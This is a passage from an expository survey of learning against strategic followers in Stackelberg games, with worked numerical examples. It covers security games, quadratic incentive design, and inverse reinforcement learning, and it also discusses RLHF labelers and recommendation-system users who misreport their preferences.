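| 0.75, 0.25 | B | 0.5, 0.25 |
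| 0.625, 0.375 | A | 0.625, 0.25 |
| 0.6875, 0.3125 | B | 0.625, 0.3125 |

The undecided part halves with each trial. An attacker who wanted to pass as fully opposed to the defender would have to attack B in the third trial, where A is worth 0.75 to him and B only 0.625. With a long enough delay, that loss outweighs what he would gain from the lie. Closer to the best coverage, lying still loses him little, so the defender subtracts a small margin from each minimum. At the end she lowers the coverage of the target she wants him to attack by a little more, so that he clearly prefers it.

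The number of trials the method needs is roughly proportional to $n$, the number of targets, compared with $n^3$ in earlier work by Peng and colleagues. The method therefore improves on that work even when the attacker is honest.

Ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors, the regret bounds against a follower with horizon $T_\gamma$ are:

| Setting | Regret over $T$ rounds |
|---|---|
| Security game with $n$ targets | $n(\log T+T_\gamma)$ |
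| Selling to a buyer with a fixed value | $\log T+T_\gamma$ |
| Selling to a buyer whose value varies at random | $\sqrt T+T_\gamma$ |
| Classifying people who alter their $d$ features | $T_\gamma^{1/4}\sqrt d\;T^{3/4}$ |

In the first three settings, the follower's patience adds a fixed amount to the leader's regret, and this amount matters less as play goes on.

The guarantee for general Stackelberg games is far weaker. The leader has to try random commitments to find the region where the right follower action is a best response, and her regret bound includes a factor of one over the volume of a ball that fits inside that region. Even in the most favorable case, this factor is about 1,300 if she has five actions and over six trillion if she has eleven.

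### How patient is the follower?

The leader needs to know $\gamma$ to choose the delay. If she doesn't know it, Haghtalab and colleagues have her run about $\log T$ searches side by side, with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Each search produces a range of possible coverages. The ranges from the slow searches are reliable, but the follower may have distorted those from the fast ones, so she starts with the slowest search and adds faster ones as long as all the ranges still overlap. She then plays a coverage from the overlap. In security games this raises her regret to about $n\log T(\log T+T_\gamma)$. It is an open question whether she can avoid the extra factor.

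In practice, the delay may be very long. Suppose a poacher discounts by 1 percent a week, so that a payoff a year away is worth 59 percent of the same payoff today. If rangers change their patrols weekly, holding his lies to 0.01 takes a delay of 917 weeks, or more than 17 years. Shorter rounds wouldn't help, because he would discount less from one round to the next. In calendar time, the delay is always several times his horizon.

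The defense therefore suits settings where followers want their payoffs soon. Amin and colleagues give the example of advertisers trying to reach people who have just looked at their products, since the value of such an ad falls quickly. The defense also works if a new follower from the same population occasionally replaces the old one, as long as no follower cares what happens after leaving. A smuggling ring whose members all care about the ring's future would count as one patient follower.

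### A patient follower in a quadratic game

Delay gains the leader nothing against a follower who doesn't discount future payoffs. Güçlü, Bose and Başar studied such a follower in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, where the follower can manipulate only to a limited extent.

The leader chooses a number $u$ and the follower a number $v$. Both want to keep their costs low:

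$$c_L=(\zeta-u-v)^2+2u^2+\beta v^2,\qquad c_F=(\zeta-u-v)^2+v^2.$$

One can think of $\zeta$ as the size of a job, which only the follower knows, and of $u$ and $v$ as the players' contributions. Both suffer if part of the job remains undone. Each pays for their own contribution, and the leader also bears a cost for his. ($\beta$ is a known positive number here, unrelated to the price cuts above.)

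The leader forms an estimate $z$ of $\zeta$ and commits to the rule $u=av+kz$. She sets $a$ and $k$ so that, if her estimate is correct, the follower's best response leads to the outcome she would pick if she controlled both contributions. For $\beta=1$ this gives $a=0$ and $k=1/5$, so she contributes a fifth of her estimate. The follower's best response is then $v=\zeta/2-z/10$.

The figures that follow are a calculation from the paper's formulas, with $\beta=1$ and a true type of $\zeta=1$. If the leader knows the truth, she contributes 0.2 and he contributes 0.4. Her cost is 0.40 and his is 0.32. If he deviates from his best response by $m$, his cost is

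$$2m^2+\tfrac1{50}(z-5)^2.$$

He would like her to believe that the job is five times its real size, because she would then do all of it. But a follower of type $z$ whom she has correctly identified contributes $0.4z$, so to convince her of $z$ he has to contribute that much himself. Suppose that she comes to believe whatever type he consistently acts. His cost is then $(1-0.6z)^2+(0.4z)^2$, which is lowest at $z=15/13$, or about 1.154:

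| | Her estimate | She contributes | He contributes | Her cost | His cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.320 |
| Best consistent act | 1.154 | 0.231 | 0.462 | 0.414 | 0.308 |

The follower works harder than he would like so that the leader will do the same. His lie is small, but it raises her cost by 0.0142 in every round, or 142 over 10,000 rounds. Collecting more data doesn't help her, because all of it fits the type he is pretending to be.

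### A budget for manipulation

Güçlü and colleagues limit the follower with a budget $C$. The total direct loss from his deviations, averaged over the noise in the leader's observations, may not exceed $C$. This loss is $2m^2$ per round when $\beta=1$. They assume the budget rather than derive it from the rest of the game.

Their learning rule for the leader is simple. The follower's best response is $A\zeta+Bz$, with $A=1/2$ and $B=-1/10$ for $\beta=1$. She subtracts $Bz$ from each action she observes, which removes the effect of her own estimate, and then averages the results and divides by $A$. In formula form, after cutting off any value outside the range of possible types,

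$$z_t=\frac1{At}\sum_{s<t}\,(Y_s-Bz_s),$$

where $Y_s$ is the follower's action in round $s$ plus noise. If he adds the same $m$ in every round, her estimate settles at $1+2m$.

Her wrong estimate and his deviation together raise her cost by $0.1(z-1)^2+2m^2$ per round. Whatever he gives up to manipulate her therefore adds the same amount to her cost, and her wrong estimate adds a little more. The next table applies these formulas to 10,000 rounds in which he spreads his budget evenly. It leaves out the noise and the first few rounds, when her estimate is still settling.

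| Budget | Her estimate | His total gain | Her total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.014 | 22 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.045 | 61 | 12 |
| 100 | 1.141 | 122 | 120 |
| no limit (he uses 118) | 1.154 | 123 | 142 |

At first his gain grows with the square root of the budget, while her loss grows in proportion to it. A small budget is thus very valuable to him and nearly harmless to her. (He could gain somewhat more by deviating more in early rounds, since an early observation affects every later average.)

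Güçlü and colleagues proved that the leader's worst-case regret under this rule is of order

$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C,T\}\}.$$

The $\log T$ comes from noise alone. After $t$ observations, the squared error of an average is about $1/t$, and these errors add up to about $\log T$. Manipulation doesn't change the rate until the budget exceeds $\log T$. The leader's regret then grows in proportion to the budget, up to order $T$, because a roughly rational follower never wants to use more than that. A budget of $\sqrt T$ gives regret of order $\sqrt T$, so her average loss per round still goes to zero.

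The leader doesn't need to know the budget to use this rule. Her regret is at most of order $\log T+C$ even if the follower manipulates irrationally.

### Why another learning rule would not help

No learning rule has a better worst-case rate. The proof uses imitation between two nearby types, $\zeta_0$ and $\zeta_1$, where $\zeta_1$ is slightly closer to the estimate that a follower of type $\zeta_0$ would like the leader to have. If some rule gave the leader very low regret against both types, her estimates would be accurate for both and neither would manipulate much.

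The follower of type $\zeta_0$ can now copy the other type by adding $A(\zeta_1-\zeta_0)$ to what that type would do. With the same noise, the leader sees exactly the same actions and forms the same estimates, so she concludes that he is of type $\zeta_1$. His gain depends on her accuracy, since he would gain little by imitating $\zeta_1$ if she learned it poorly.

A budget of $C$ lets the follower imitate a type at a distance of about $\sqrt{C/T}$ throughout the game. He gains an amount proportional to this distance in each round, or about $\sqrt{TC}$ in total, and loses at most about $C$ by imitating. If $C$ is no larger than $T$ and the distance is a small enough multiple of $\sqrt{C/T}$, the gain exceeds the loss. His original behavior was therefore far from his best, which contradicts the assumption that he was nearly rational. The leader must therefore have regret of at least order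 $\min\{C,T\}$ against one of the two types. The argument holds even if the follower falls short of his best result by up to order $\sqrt{T\min\{C,T\}}$.

Güçlü and colleagues proved that regret is also at least of order $\log T$. The follower's manipulation depends on his type, so it could reveal his type and help the leader learn faster than noise would normally allow. They had to show that it cannot reveal enough to lower the rate at which regret grows.

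The lower bound covers every rule that computes estimates from past observations, including rules that react slowly. It doesn't cover a leader who changes $a$ and $k$, because the paper keeps them fixed. Such a leader might be able to reduce the follower's reward for a false estimate by accepting a lower payoff when the estimate is correct.

### Exploring first and then committing

*Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games*, a 2026 workshop paper by Velicheti, Bose and Başar, has the leader explore for a while and then commit permanently. If the follower is myopic, her regret is of order $\sqrt T$ in the same quadratic game, so repeated interaction removes his advantage from knowing his type. If he looks ahead, lying may be his best strategy, and her regret can grow in proportion to $T$.

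Suppose the leader explores for 100 rounds without changing her own contribution, then uses the resulting estimate for the remaining 9,900. Suppose also that the leader considers types up to at least 5 possible and that the follower has no budget limit. The follower then has to lie only in the first 100 rounds and can play his true best response afterwards. By the formulas above, his best plan is to add about 1.6 to his contribution in each of those 100 rounds. This costs him about 510 in total and leads her to estimate his type at 4.19. In the remaining rounds, his cost is 0.013 per round instead of 0.32, and hers is 1.42 instead of 0.40.

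If the leader keeps learning, she loses far less, because her estimate of the follower's payoffs drifts back toward the truth when he stops pretending. A sharp break between learning and acting is just a simple way to organize the work when the follower is myopic, but a patient follower can use it to know exactly when he can stop sacrificing his own payoff to keep up the lie.

### When manipulation helps the leader

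Manipulation can even reduce the leader's regret, as in the earlier example where her estimates are biased. Güçlü and colleagues have her use only the latest observation there, without dividing by $A$. With $\beta=1$ and a follower of type 1, her estimates would average 0.5 if he responded honestly. He wants her to believe his type is 5, so he pushes the estimate up, which at first moves it toward the truth.

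If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, her loss without manipulation is 0.034 per round. The best amount of manipulation for her is a deviation of about 0.024, which lowers the loss to 0.0328. In the case $\beta=3/2$, which the paper works out in detail, her loss falls from 0.1461 to 0.1457 with a manipulation budget of 0.0003 per round, but rises to 0.1546 with a budget of 0.01. With $\beta=2$, even a small amount of manipulation hurts her.

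These gains are tiny compared with what she loses by using a poor rule. If she averaged her observations and divided by $A$, her loss per round against an honest follower would go to zero. The example still shows that a leader can't judge from her costs alone how much a follower is manipulating her, since her costs may fall as he manipulates her more.

### When the leader steers a learning follower

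The follower may also learn while the leader plans ahead. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews what the leader can gain from this. By changing her strategy over time, she can get more than her Stackelberg payoff from a follower who uses an ordinary no-regret algorithm. She can't if his algorithm also has no swap regret, meaning that he couldn't have gained by replacing one action with another in every round where he played it, such as switching from column 1 to column 2.

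*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2025) analyzes such followers by reducing the repeated game to a single round in which the follower approximately best responds. The reduction is much like that of Haghtalab and colleagues. The results also cover contracts and persuasion.

A follower with a private type has more to lose because, according to *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025), a leader who adapts to what she observes can eventually take his entire surplus if he uses any no-regret algorithm. The paper constructs an algorithm that prevents this by testing whether her policy is staying the same.

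A similar test helps against the leader in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, who first makes one of the follower's actions rewarding and then exploits his habit of choosing it. In simulations, the leader lost on average in random matrix games and gained slightly in security games. In a game chosen to suit her strategy, a follower who watched for sudden changes in his rewards stopped being exploited after three rounds.

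## What this means for systems that learn preferences from strategic subjects

A system that learns what people want and then acts on it is like the leader in a Stackelberg game. The person it observes is the follower, the preferences it learns correspond to the payoffs the leader learns, and the system's resulting action is its commitment. Theorems about Stackelberg games apply to a real system only as far as it meets their assumptions.

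Two common techniques have this form. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, from an agent's behavior, assuming the agent acts nearly optimally for it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward function to their choices, and further training steers the model toward answers that score highly.

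### What carries over and what may not

A person who consistently acts on a false reward is as hard to detect as the follower who acted as if $a$ were 0.99. The false reward fits everything the person does, so more data only makes the learner more certain of it. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) proposes judging a learned reward by the decisions it leads to rather than by whether it matches the true one. This test is sensible for honest subjects, but a consistent pretender's false reward would also pass it, because the learner's decisions are the best ones against someone who keeps behaving that way.

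Subjects of these systems, like the followers, have a reason to lie when the system uses its estimate of their preferences to decide how to treat them. A buyer gains a lot by hiding his interest from a seller who will use it to set his price, but nothing by hiding it from a researcher who only publishes averages. Whether a fitting procedure is safe can therefore depend on how its estimates are used.

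Real systems may also lack other features of these games. The follower usually knows the leader's payoffs, but few people know exactly what a platform maximizes. A user and a music service mostly want the same thing, unlike an attacker and a defender, who disagree about every target. A reward model pools many people's answers, so one person's lie may have little effect. People also choose inconsistently, whereas a follower in these games always plays an exact best response. These differences matter, but none of them reliably removes the problem.

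### Hiding preferences from an observer

The closest match to the earlier theory is research on agents that hide their utility from an inverse learner. In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry studied a radar that adapts its signals to a target, while the target tries to infer the radar's utility so that it can jam the radar.

The observer's method for inferring an agent's utility comes from consumer economics. Suppose an agent spends a budget of 1 on two resources, and its performance is the product of the two amounts. The observer sets the prices and sees what the agent buys. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function explains the purchases exactly when a set of linear inequalities has a solution, and each solution gives the observer one candidate utility. The agent's true utility is easy to recover if it satisfies the inequalities by a wide margin.

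At prices of 1 and 2, an honest agent buys 1/2 of the first resource and 1/4 of the second. When the prices swap, so do the amounts. At either pair of prices, the bundle it bought at the other pair would have cost 1.25, well over budget. The agent can shrink this gap by responding less to prices:

| Purchases at prices 1 and 2 | Performance | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4 (honest) | 0.125 | 1.25 |
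| 5/12, 7/24 | 0.122 | 1.125 |
| 1/3, 1/3 | 0.111 | 1 |

In the second row, the gap is half as large and performance is less than 3 percent lower, because small changes near an optimum have little effect on performance. In the last row, the gap is gone and performance is 11 percent lower. The agent is again using imitative deception, since it now buys the same bundle at both pairs of prices, just as an agent that needs the two resources in equal amounts would.

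*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes the choice with a masking coefficient between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the margin the agent removes. The coefficient is one half in the second row and 1 in the last. In simulations, Pattanayak and colleagues found that a small deliberate loss of performance was enough to hide most of the radar's strategy. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the same three researchers worked out how an agent can hide its resource limits when the observer already knows its utility. They also bound the probability that the masking fails because the agent has only a noisy view of the utility the observer has set.

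*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) extends the idea to agents that make a sequence of decisions. Such an agent can lead an observer to any wrong conclusion about its reward, lead the observer to one particular wrong conclusion, or leave the observer unsure between two possible rewards. For each kind of deception, the paper bounds how much reward the agent gives up. Leading the observer to one particular wrong conclusion is closest to what a follower does in a Stackelberg game.

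These results concern a naive observer, since Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the target doesn't know the radar is masking anything. They note that a Stackelberg game with the target as leader would be a more general model, but leave it to future work because a unique pure equilibrium may not exist.

Inverse learners are becoming more like leaders. In older work, they only watched demonstrations. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) has the learner interact with the expert it is learning from, and allows each to have any rewards. One of its examples is a vehicle that meets a pedestrian at an intersection. A pedestrian who crosses there every day might step out more boldly than he would like, to teach the vehicle to yield. This is only an analogy, but the setting meets all the theory's conditions for a follower to gain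 by faking its payoffs.

### When choices are noisy

Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, argue that the earlier theorems are too pessimistic about real people. Their leader is a regulator who subsidizes greener choices and wants to pay each person only as much as it takes to persuade them. The regulator infers a person's profile from past choices, which vary randomly from day to day. A person who wants a larger subsidy has to choose as someone with a different profile would, and Araldo and colleagues call the resulting loss the "cost of manipulation".

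The following example uses their formulas. A traveler chooses between bus and car, and each option's value varies randomly with a scale of 1. A car trip does 4 units more harm than a bus trip, and the regulator minimizes harm plus subsidies. For a traveler who on average likes both equally, the best subsidy per bus trip is 0.79. For one who prefers the car by 2, it is 2. The table gives the true average payoff per trip of a traveler who likes both equally:

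| | Regulator pays 0.79 | Regulator pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts honestly | 1.17 | 2.13 |
| Acts as if preferring the car | 0.72 | 1.69 |

If the traveler could just report a preference for the car, the payoff would rise from 1.17 to 2.13. Faking that preference through behavior means taking the car half the time even with the larger subsidy, so the payoff rises only to 1.69. Mistakes by the regulator make lying even less attractive, because an honest traveler sometimes gets the larger subsidy by mistake and a pretender sometimes gets the smaller one. If the regulator classifies each kind of behavior correctly with the same probability, lying raises the traveler's payoff only when that probability is above about 73 percent.

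Araldo and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gain from manipulation that falls as profiles become harder to tell apart. In simulations with data on how Londoners travel, making profiles harder to tell apart also deterred manipulation. A regulator may therefore do better with less accurate classification.

The protection can be brief, though. In this example, after three trips at the smaller subsidy, the regulator can classify either behavior correctly at least 77 percent of the time, which makes lying profitable again. Uncertainty lasts much longer when two profiles are nearly alike, but their subsidies are then nearly alike too, so there is little to gain from lying.

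The criticism of the earlier work is also only partly fair, since the follower there does have to act according to his fake payoffs. But he often loses nothing by doing so, because when those payoffs make several options tie, he can choose the one he truly prefers. Random choice removes this freedom, so a traveler who pretends to love cars has to actually drive.

Araldo and colleagues argue that a government can't give people randomized incentives or use rules too complex to explain, so their regulator announces one fixed subsidy per profile. This restriction would rule out the randomized menus that did so well in the earlier examples. They also cite research in which some people worked less to qualify for a subsidy for the underemployed, as evidence that people act out false profiles.

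### People who rate a language model's answers

In RLHF, one learner learns from many subjects. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models $k$ labelers who each want the trained system to follow their own preferences. The learner wants to maximize the labelers' average payoff, so the conflict is among the labelers. A labeler's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's known features.

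Suppose there are two features, brevity and politeness. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, while answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on politeness. Labeler 1 cares only about brevity and labeler 2 only about politeness:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2's true reward | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 1's reward if he claims to dislike politeness | 0 | 3/4 |
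| Total with that claim | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both labelers are honest, the system learns to give answer A. If labeler 1 answers the comparisons as if he liked brevity as much as he disliked politeness, the system learns to give answer B. His payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 0.

The lie would be hard to notice. The standard model of such comparisons is the quantal response formula with $\lambda=1$ and the two answers in place of targets. Under this model, Labeler 1 would choose B about 56 percent of the time when honest, and the lie raises this to 68 percent. Either rate could come from an honest labeler with some set of tastes.

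Methods that protect the worst-off labeler are vulnerable to the same lie. Suppose labeler 2 instead gives both features a weight of 1/2. Answer A is worth 1/2 to each labeler, while B is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and 3/8 to labeler 2, so a learner who maximizes the lowest reward picks A. If labeler 1 claims A is worthless to him, the learner picks B.

One labeler's lie can distort the result even when there are many labelers. In the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct, all labelers but one have the same mild preference. The last claims to care intensely about a feature that actually matters to nobody. The learner then picks an answer rich in that feature and almost worthless to everyone. Even the liar gains very little from it, but he would have got nothing by being honest.

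A learner could use a strategyproof method, under which no labeler can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with $k$ labelers, every such method in some cases achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total value. The proof turns the learning method into a voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a voting rule has at least three possible winners and no voter can manipulate it, it must always follow the same voter. Suppose there are ten labelers. Labeler 1 most prefers an answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others. All ten value a second answer at 1 or nearly 1. A method that always follows labeler 1 yields a total of 1 when almost 10 was possible. Randomizing between methods doesn't improve the bound.

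When a system learns from many labelers, requiring honesty can lose almost all of the achievable value. By contrast, a leader's best incentive-compatible menu was never worse for her than her best single strategy.

### A median instead of an average

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by adding an assumption and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm estimates each labeler's feature weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for estimation error, it chooses the behavior with the best worst-case result across all sets of weights that are plausible given the data.

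A median is harder to manipulate than an average. If three labelers weight a feature at −0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the labeler at 0.9 can raise the average as far as he likes by exaggerating, but the median stays at 0.5. He can change the median only by claiming a weight below 0.5, which moves it further from the 0.9 he wants.

This argument covers one feature at a time. To extend it to several, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the system can set the average level of each feature independently. The best behavior then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes the rest. A labeler can do no better than report honestly on each feature.

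Answers A and B break this assumption, since more brevity comes with less politeness. Suppose three labelers choose between them, with these weights:

| | Brevity | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Labeler 3 | 2 | 0.7 |

With medians of 1 and 0.7, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.75, so the system gives A. Labeler 1 slightly prefers B. If he claims a weight of 2 for brevity, the median for brevity rises to 2, and B wins 1.5 to 1.35. The assumption thus excludes the sort of trade-off that makes people disagree about answers.

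Where it holds, nobody could gain by lying if the learner knew each labeler's reported weights exactly. With $n$ comparisons per labeler and $d$ features, a labeler can gain at most an amount of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, multiplied by a factor for how well the comparisons cover everything the system might learn to do. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this bound. Errors in the estimates can put a median on the wrong side of zero and make lying profitable, so noise has the opposite effect here from the one it has in the subsidy example.

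With $k$ labelers who each make $n$ comparisons, the system's loss compared with the best behavior is of order $\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}$, again with a factor for coverage. Adding labelers shrinks the first term, because the median comes closer to the average, but enlarges the second. To reduce both, $n$ has to grow faster than $k^2$, which is a lot to ask of people who rate answers by hand.

These results are theoretical and assume rewards that are linear in known features. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave other rewards to future work. They suggest that labelers might push their own views but don't measure how often this happens. Labelers paid by the hour may not care how the model turns out, while volunteers rating answers on a political topic may care a great deal.

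### Users who train their recommendations

There is experimental evidence that people change their behavior to influence what a recommendation system learns. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analyzed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. Everyone heard songs chosen at random from the same pool, so the groups could differ only in what they believed about the algorithm.

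Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and the rest thought the study was about the general population's taste. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average, skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more information.

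Before the second session, some participants learned that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second 6.4. The second group also used the like and dislike buttons less than participants who received neither message, although its instructions didn't mention the buttons. This makes it less likely that these participants were just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

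Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that information about the algorithm had a larger effect on people who expected recommendations, as it should if people respond to the information in order to get better recommendations. They suggest that people bring habits from services such as Spotify. This is plausible, but it makes the effect of the information alone weaker evidence of planning than the effect of expecting recommendations.

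In a survey after the experiment, about 47 percent of participants described behaving strategically on the platforms they normally use. This figure is rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the results varied a lot. Some people hid their tastes, for example by ignoring songs they liked so that similar ones wouldn't fill their feed. Others tried to help, like the participant who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they liked the band, and explained, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm." The experiment didn't test whether these strategies get people better recommendations.

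Users also report behaving strategically. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed TikTok users, and nearly 60 percent said they actively shaped their feeds. Some watched videos that didn't interest them to the end because they wanted more from the same category. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 of 100 surveyed users said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people see, some of them to promote content they believe the algorithm suppresses. Having many subjects may therefore make manipulation stronger if they act together.

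By contrast, *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users will simply pick what they like, because working out how a complex system will react takes more effort than it is worth. This is compatible with the survey results, since many people may use simple tricks while few or none work out anything close to the best lie.

### Lies between parties who want the same thing

Haupt and colleagues also have a model in which users distort their behavior even though the platform's goals are identical to theirs. The platform first commits to a recommendation rule. It then shows a new user random videos in a short trial and recommends one kind of video based on what the user watched.

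In the main example, majority users like majority and mainstream videos, and minority users like minority and mainstream videos. Suppose a minority user enjoys 95 percent of minority videos and 95 percent of mainstream videos. The trial shows one video on average, equally likely to be any of the three kinds, and the later recommendations matter twice as much as the trial. The platform recommends minority videos to anyone who has watched a minority video or has watched nothing, and majority videos to everyone else.

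In the model, a minority user gains 0.32 from watching the mainstream videos they enjoy during the trial. But watching them also creates a 20 percent chance that the platform mistakes the user for a member of the majority, which lowers their expected later enjoyment by 0.38, so they skip those videos. The platform never sees minority users watch mainstream content and concludes that they don't like it. Haupt and colleagues proved that in games with two types of user, each member of a group that distorts its behavior would be at least as well off if the others in the group stopped.

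A platform that anticipates this behavior does at least as well for its users as a naive one, since it could always use the naive rule. But it needs to know how common each type of user is, as does a leader designing a menu to maximize her average payoff. If it knows less, it could promise to ignore whether users watch mainstream videos when it makes recommendations, which would remove the reason for skipping them. It could also rely more on buttons for stating preferences directly, because pressing a button doesn't require users to give up a video they would enjoy.

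Strategic behavior can also help both sides. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives a stylized example in which a user avoids clicking on a few unusual comedies they enjoy, because the clicks would lead the platform to misjudge their taste. Both the user and the platform do better than if the user had clicked on everything they liked. The user corrects for a crude learning rule, much as the follower in the quadratic game partly corrected the leader's biased estimate.

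### Misinforming one's own agent

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) showed that people often have a reason to misreport their preferences even to software that works only for them. In the paper's model, each user tells a learning agent how much outcomes are worth to the user, and the agents then play a game against each other many times. Each agent uses a no-regret algorithm to try to maximize the payoffs its user reported.

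In the game with rows U and D from the first section, U is always better for the row player, so the agents of honest users learn to play U and L, and the row player gets 2. If the row player instead tells its agent that D against L is worth 5, when it is really worth 1, the agents' average play settles at a probability of 1/2 on each row and 1/4 on column L. The row player's true payoff is then 3, and it approaches 3.5, the Stackelberg leader's payoff in this game, as the claimed payoff grows.

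The row player fools its agent in order to change what the other agent learns. The false report works as a commitment because it makes the row player's agent play D often enough to have this effect. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that a player with a dominant action gains by misreporting if the Stackelberg outcome differs from the ordinary equilibrium and the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports.

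They found the same incentive in the market that von Stackelberg studied, where two firms choose how much to produce. Let the price be 1 minus total output, and let each unit cost either firm 1/2 to make:

| Costs reported to the agents | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6, 1/6 | 1/36, 1/36 |
| Firm 1 reports 3/8 | 1/4, 1/8 | 1/32, 1/64 |
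| Both report 2/5 | 1/5, 1/5 | 1/50, 1/50 |

If firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces more and the other firm's agent learns to produce less. Firm 1 ends up producing exactly what a Stackelberg leader would. But the other firm can do the same. When each firm's report is the best response to the other's, both report a cost of 2/5 and both earn less than if they had been honest. By contrast, in the game with a dominant action that Kolumbus and Nisan analyze, both players are better off when both misreport.

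These are theorems about what no-regret agents converge to, and Kolumbus and Nisan didn't test whether real users behave this way. They have online advertising in mind, where advertisers already enter their values into software that bids for them. In a companion paper on auctions, they found that users gain by misreporting their values to their agents in a second-price auction, even though a person who bids directly should bid their true value. Users prefer to tell their agents the truth in a first-price auction, where a person should bid below their value.
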